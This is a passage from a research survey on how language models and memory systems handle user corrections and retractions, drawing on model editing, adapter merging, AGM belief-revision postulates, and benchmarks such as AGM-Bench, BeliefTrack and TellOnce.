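Undoing one edit at a time usually did less harm to the others. Edits made with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which can spread a change over several layers, were generally harder to separate.

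Undoing an edit isn't quite the same as contraction, which can't add new beliefs. Jiang and colleagues aim to restore the model's original answer, which the edited model had given up. Restoring the original behavior is usually the better aim for user corrections. If a user says "forget what I told you about length", the assistant still has to write replies of some length, and its default is a sensible choice.

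A system that stores separately trained adapters and combines them by addition doesn't need such repairs, because it can subtract any one of them. Adding the same adapter back restores the earlier weights, which is the harmless part of the Recovery postulate. The system can avoid the unwanted part, because the user who asked for sources again after dropping her footnotes would get a new adapter for citing sources, and her old footnote adapter would stay out unless someone put it back.

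### Whether an edit is a revision at all

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase and colleagues, 2024) questions whether these techniques revise beliefs at all. Research on model editing has adopted the goals of belief revision, and the paper lists twelve problems with doing so. They concern what the right result of an edit would be, how to test for it, and whether language models have editable beliefs.

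An edit often leaves open what else the model should change. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both Canadian, or both something else. Similarly, a user who says "you cannot do both" leaves open which one to give up. The rational conclusion also depends on the model's other beliefs, so judging its response requires knowing what those are.

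Edits also lack context. A typical edit is a pair such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source, evidence or conversation. Language models may also not have a single set of beliefs, if they express the views of different characters in different contexts. Even if a model has learned some way of revising beliefs, there is no obvious reason fine-tuning on a few inputs and outputs would trigger it.

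User corrections avoid some of these problems. The source is normally the user, and a system can store the date and the conversation. It also matters less whether a model believes its replies should be short than whether they are short. But the objection about fine-tuning still applies in full. A few hundred examples of brief answers can train a model to write briefly, but they don't include the information that the user has changed her mind, or which of her earlier requests the new one replaces.

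Hase and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the correct result of an edit is known exactly. They trained a small language model from scratch on sentences generated from a database of facts, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After each edit, the Bayesian model gives the correct probability for every related statement. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from these. The Bayesian standard doesn't assume Success, AGM's requirement that the newest input always be accepted, so that requirement can't explain the failure.

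### Opposed preferences

Most of these experiments combine different tasks or separate facts, and none merges two adapters trained on opposite instructions. The re-editing experiment by Gu and colleagues comes closest, but it repeatedly edits facts in one model instead of merging adapters. A simple, direct test would be to train one adapter for short replies, one for long replies and one for British spelling, combine them in every order, and measure the length and spelling of the replies.

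In the table, "proved" refers to a mathematical argument, "measured" to experiments on tasks or facts, and "unknown" to cases that neither covers.

| Postulate or demand | Merging that ignores order | Merging one at a time | Repeated editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Proved: incompatible with Consistency when corrections conflict | Measured: newer tasks can do worst. Unknown for opposed corrections | Measured: the newest answer usually gains on the old one, but the model often doesn't choose it |
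| Consistency | Proved: incompatible with Success when corrections conflict | Unknown | Measured: fails when old consequences remain beside a new fact |
| Closure | Unknown | Unknown | Measured: often fails |
| Inclusion and Vacuity | Measured: often fail, even for separate tasks | Measured: often fail | Measured: fail for some methods when edits share a subject |
| Extensionality | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
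| Superexpansion and Subexpansion | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| C2 | Proved: fails unless opposite requests have the same effect | Unknown | Measured: fails, since a restored fact leaves traces |
| Undoing one correction and keeping the rest | Proved: exact for addition of separately trained adapters | Unknown | Measured: ranges from good to poor |
| Recovery | Proved: holds for addition if the same adapter returns | Unknown | Unknown |

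## Do language models revise correctly when they can read the corrections?

Instead of using formal belief revision, a system could keep every correction in order and have a capable model read the whole record before each reply. The model could recognise that the remark about haiku was a joke, or that a user who has left her law firm probably no longer needs statutes. Formal operators do not make those judgements, because they start from messages that someone has already interpreted.

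A model that reads the record of corrections can still fail in two ways. It can misidentify the current rules, for instance by keeping a request that the user has withdrawn, or it can identify them correctly and then not follow them. Better revision helps only with the first failure, because the second happens even when the model has the correct rules.

### Accepting the new and losing the old

In an early test, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Belief Revision*, 2024) gave about 30 models simple inferences, such as that a student with an essay to finish will study late in the library. They then added a premise that either cast doubt on the conclusion (the library has to stay open) or only gave another reason for it (she may have textbooks to read). Models that were good at dropping the conclusion when the new premise cast doubt on it tended to drop it even when the premise didn't.

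*AGM-Bench* (2026) tests seven models on the postulates themselves, using 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. The models include o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models released in January 2025. All seven usually satisfied Success (accepting the new statement) and Consistency (avoiding contradictions). But they systematically violated Inclusion, the benchmark's test of minimal change, and Preservation, its test of whether unrelated beliefs stay stable. Over several revisions, the models kept information that a later message had retracted and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect.

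Preservation in this sense matters to users, but the AGM postulates don't require it. Full meet revision, for instance, satisfies all eight postulates but would fail this test. The models also fail differently from merged adapters. A model that reads the corrections usually accepts the newest one but may lose others, while a merge that ignores order can't reliably accept the newest one.

The two reasoning models did better than the chat models on a single revision but got worse faster over several. This decline doesn't necessarily put them behind the chat models, but it does make success on one correction a poor predictor of success on twenty. If a model handles each revision correctly 95% of the time and never repairs a mistake, its set of rules will be correct after twenty revisions only 36% of the time.

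### Withdrawing one of two reasons

Suppose a user has asked for sources in footnotes and also for a list of links at the end. Both requests imply that replies should cite sources. If she withdraws the request for footnotes, replies should still cite sources. A belief base gives this result automatically because the entry for the list of links remains and still implies it.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested this kind of case on ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so the answer is B, but the user then withdraws the priority. The answer should stay B if B also has the highest score, and change otherwise.

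The table shows average accuracy in percent for immediate answers and for answers given after a brief written reason. bAbI is a set of simple stories in which the model keeps track of changes. FOLIO and ProofWriter test logical inference.

| Task | Before the retraction | Answer should stay: immediate | Answer should stay: with reason | Answer should change: immediate | Answer should change: with reason |
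|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

On the first task, the models nearly always changed their answer when they should have, but more than half the time they also gave up an answer that was still right. Some of their written reasons show that they treated a retraction as an instruction to do the opposite. After one candidate lost priority, the model compared only the other two, as if the user had disqualified that candidate. A model with this habit might stop citing sources altogether after the user withdrew the request for footnotes.

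In cases where the answer should stay the same, telling the models to look at the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points on average, and a general request to be accurate raised it by 1.4. Training an adapter for each task raised it by 32 to 53 points. But an adapter trained only on choosing candidates added 2 to 6 points on the other tasks, so the models may have learned the pattern of one task more than a general way of handling retractions.

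Small models can also err by keeping conclusions they should revise. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) made minimal changes to the premises of logic problems. When the right answer changed, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B kept their old answer 60% of the time. A designer can't correct both errors just by making a model more or less likely to revise its conclusions.

Keeping withdrawn text away from the model may help. In the experiments by Park and colleagues, the withdrawn statement stayed in the conversation, and the model had to disregard it. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks stated in one message with the same tasks spread over a dialogue in which the user changes some requirements. Eight models produced significantly fewer fully correct solutions from the dialogues. The final requirements were identical, so the difficulty lay in recovering them. Keeping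 an explicit list of active requirements raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467, which supports storing the current rules separately from the history.

### Training a model to revise

In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on belief revision. Their benchmark, BeliefTrack, uses puzzles in which a program can compute the correct belief state after every message. In one puzzle, the model is given groups of three numbers, each labeled as fitting or not fitting a hidden rule, and lists the candidate rules that are still possible. If 3, 8, 1 fits, the rule can't be "ascending order" but may be "sum greater than 10". If a later message corrects the label to "doesn't fit", the sum rule is ruled out and "ascending order" becomes possible again. The other puzzle works the same way with faults in an electrical circuit.

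The training method was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. If A is the model's list and B is the correct one, the reward is the share of items that the two have in common:

reward = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A model that lists rules 2 and 3 when the answer is rules 1 and 2 scores one third. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B failed on the number puzzles, where a puzzle counts as failed if any of several attempts at it fails.

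| Failure | Untrained | Told to track its beliefs | Trained on number puzzles | Trained on circuit puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a list that should stay the same | 47.0% | 49.0% | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Gives a wrong list after a correction | 60.0% | 69.0% | 8.0% | 34.0% |
| Goes wrong because of an irrelevant remark | 83.7% | 81.4% | 18.6% | 41.9% |

Across two models and both puzzles, training cut failures by an average of 70.9%. It also helped on the puzzle the model hadn't trained on, and against irrelevant remarks, which the training didn't include. Without training, models failed more often when the gap between a wrong label and its correction was longer, which suggests they may also struggle when a message in June overturns one from January.

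The adapters used in training contained a general skill and no user's corrections. The corrections stay in the text, in order, so the proof against merging that ignores order doesn't apply. A developer could train one such adapter for everyone and keep each user's corrections in an ordinary record.

However, the puzzles fix in advance which messages count as evidence. In real conversations, an irritated aside may be the correction. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter out distractions could become less responsive to legitimate feedback. The puzzles also have one right answer, but a correction like "you cannot do both" doesn't specify which request to drop.

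### Estimating a preference and using it

A model could weigh all the corrections as evidence instead of applying each one as a rule. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models do this when evidence arrives one message at a time. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, both from 2024, and had 3 to 70 billion parameters.

In the simplest test, the model sees a series of coin flips and predicts the next one. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads after h heads in n flips is

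(1 + h) / (2 + n)

With a uniform prior, three heads in four flips give an estimated probability of heads of 4/6, or about 0.67. Small models' estimates often stayed too close to one half, while larger models' estimates tended to move too far towards 0 or 1. If a larger model treated user requests the same way, it might become nearly certain that a user wants short replies after three requests out of four asked for them.

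In another test, models saw a user's film ratings, worked out which of four types of user this was, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. Similarly, an assistant could work out that a user likes brevity but not apply this to a new kind of task.

The models also favoured a person more when they talked with that person about a quarrel than when they only read the same account. An assistant deciding whether a user's latest message was a slip is in the same position, since it is talking to the person whose message it must judge. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models can update roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but get worse at it over long interactions.

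### Reading a rule and breaking it

Zhou and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that models break rules they can read. In 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents, they found 142 cases in which an agent had violated a correction. They built 19 new tasks with 29 checks from some of these cases and used the rest to build the memories. The table shows the average share of checks that six models passed.

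| Available to the agent | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with a scope and explicit checks | 70.1% |

Leaving out irrelevant rules made almost no difference, so the agents' problem wasn't that 29 rules were too many to read. Agents often acknowledged a correction or repeated it in their plan, then failed to carry it out. Zhou and colleagues call this the access-compliance gap. Similarly, most failures of the memory system Kumiho occurred after it had retrieved the right memory.

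Their own system, TellOnce, turns corrections into rules. It first decides whether a message should have a lasting effect. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is temporary, but the same request for the whole project becomes a project rule. If the meaning or scope remains unclear, the system creates no active rule. Otherwise it compares the request with its existing rules and keeps, revises, replaces, splits or adds entries. For a user who likes concise answers, "be detailed this time" leaves the stored rule unchanged, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes it.

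TellOnce attaches exceptions to the rules they modify and requires every change to be based on the user's own words. It removes an old requirement only if she explicitly retracts it. In effect, it filters messages and then lets the latest lasting correction override earlier ones, while preserving whatever she didn't mention. But it has no separate step that searches for conflicts among three or more rules, so it could miss the clash among the requests about meeting summaries, since the user never retracted any of them.

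The system also prepares a check for each rule that can be checked reliably, and the other rules serve only as guidance. For example, a program can check a word limit, and a language model can judge whether an edited file still explains why a workaround is necessary. During later tasks, a failed check can block an action or make the agent revise its work, up to three times per user message. In a trial with 12 checkable rules, TellOnce produced fully valid checks for eight.

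Zhou and colleagues tested the reconciliation step on 16 real corrections. The system chose the right kind of change in 15 cases, and in 13 it also identified the right existing rule. These results are encouraging, but 16 cases are too few to establish how reliable the system is.

In the larger experiment, the system learned from the corrections of three simulated users, then faced new tasks without further feedback. In ClawArena, agents work with files that change during a task, and the MemoryArena tasks involve planning trips. The table shows the percentage of requests in which the agent broke at least one applicable preference. PGMem was the best competing memory system.

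| Tasks and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as text only | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 14.5 |

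The rules-as-text column helps separate the two failures. In the travel tasks, most of the improvement came from giving the agent a good list of rules, and checks added little. On ClawArena, the list accounted for about two thirds of the improvement with the two GPT models, but only about two fifths with Haiku. Most of the rest came from checking and revising the work. The remaining violations could have either cause, since the system may never have learned some of the users' preferences.

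TellOnce had little effect on how well the agents did the tasks themselves, but choosing the relevant rules became harder as rules accumulated. The system found 93.3% of the relevant rules when there were 47 in total, and 80.0% when there were 497. For a user with hundreds of corrections, it could therefore leave out one in five applicable rules before the agent starts.

The main experiment froze each system's memory after the learning phase, so it doesn't show how well TellOnce handles a user who keeps changing her mind. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested rule changes mainly in small, controlled trials.

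### Will stronger models close the gap?

Most of these results come from small or old models, and none from the strongest models of late 2026. Low scores for a model with 7 billion parameters are weak evidence of how a current flagship would do. On the number puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B gave a wrong list after a correction in 98% of cases, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B did so in only 60%. Models may well stop having trouble with simple retractions, since a brief written reason already helped so much.

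Increasing model size alone has improved results less dependably. When a retraction should have left the choice of candidate unchanged, Qwen3-14B was correct 17% of the time and the smaller Qwen3-4B 29%. In the Gemma 3 family, the larger model did better, with 75% against 62%. The larger models in BayesBench were better at identifying a user's type, but not reliably better at using that knowledge.

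In the TellOnce experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 91.6% of the travel questions and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 56.7% when each had all its learned rules as text. They broke a preference almost equally often, in 16.9% and 16.8% of cases respectively. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because each model had its own set of learned rules and Sol ran with less reasoning effort. Still, it is a direct example of one model being much better than another at a task without following preferences any better.

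*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger set of 25 models on six-month histories of simulated users. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of five-option questions correctly, and most models did no better than chance. These results look worse than they are, partly because the test includes only questions that five other models had answered wrongly without the history, which makes it unusually hard. The users also never stated their new preferences. For example, when a restaurant owner who liked storytelling announces a run for city council, the model must infer that she now prefers step-by-step plans, which a careful human assistant might also fail to guess.

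When models answered incorrectly about a preference that had changed, they chose the old preference more than a third of the time. Picking at random among the four wrong answers would have produced that choice a quarter of the time. This is evidence that models hold on to old preferences, but the test doesn't show what they would do after an explicit correction.

A stronger model also can't recover information that the record lacks, such as whether "stop being so formal" reflects a change of mind. It may guess better or ask when it should, but it still has to assume which kind of change is more likely. If it makes that assumption again for every reply, it may treat the same two corrections differently on different days. A stored decision avoids this, and the user can inspect it.

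### What a decisive test would contain

A decisive test needs real users who correct an assistant over months of their own work. *CAPTURE* (2026) comes closer than most studies, with forty participants who each completed four to six sessions over two to three weeks. Its method for tracking preferences had a smaller advantage on their histories than on the researchers' own simulated data. *Why Bother Me Again?* covers four months, with 99 sessions for each simulated user, but each preference changes at most once, so no user can drop a habit and later return to it.

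The researchers would also need to know which corrections still apply, which participants could confirm in writing after each change. The sequences should include returns to an old preference, conflicts that appear only among three or more corrections, and cases where a participant withdraws one request but another supports the same behaviour. Some corrections should also appear in two wordings, since Extensionality requires the same result for both.

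Each model would then do the same tasks under four conditions: with no corrections, with the full record, with the list that the user confirmed, and with that list plus checks. Suppose a model follows 60% of the applicable rules with the full record, 75% with the confirmed list and 90% with the list plus checks. Of the 40-point shortfall with the full record, 15 points come from working out the wrong rules and 25 from breaking rules on a correct list. Checks recover 15 of those 25 points. A fifth condition, with a list that a formal method produced from the same record, would show whether the method works out the current rules better than the model does.

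The test should compare the strongest current models with their predecessors, on records of perhaps 5, 20 and 100 corrections. If a model does as well with a record of 100 corrections as with the confirmed list, formal revision adds little for that model. If the difference between its results with the record and with the list grows as the record gets longer, the system needs a better way to track which corrections still apply.
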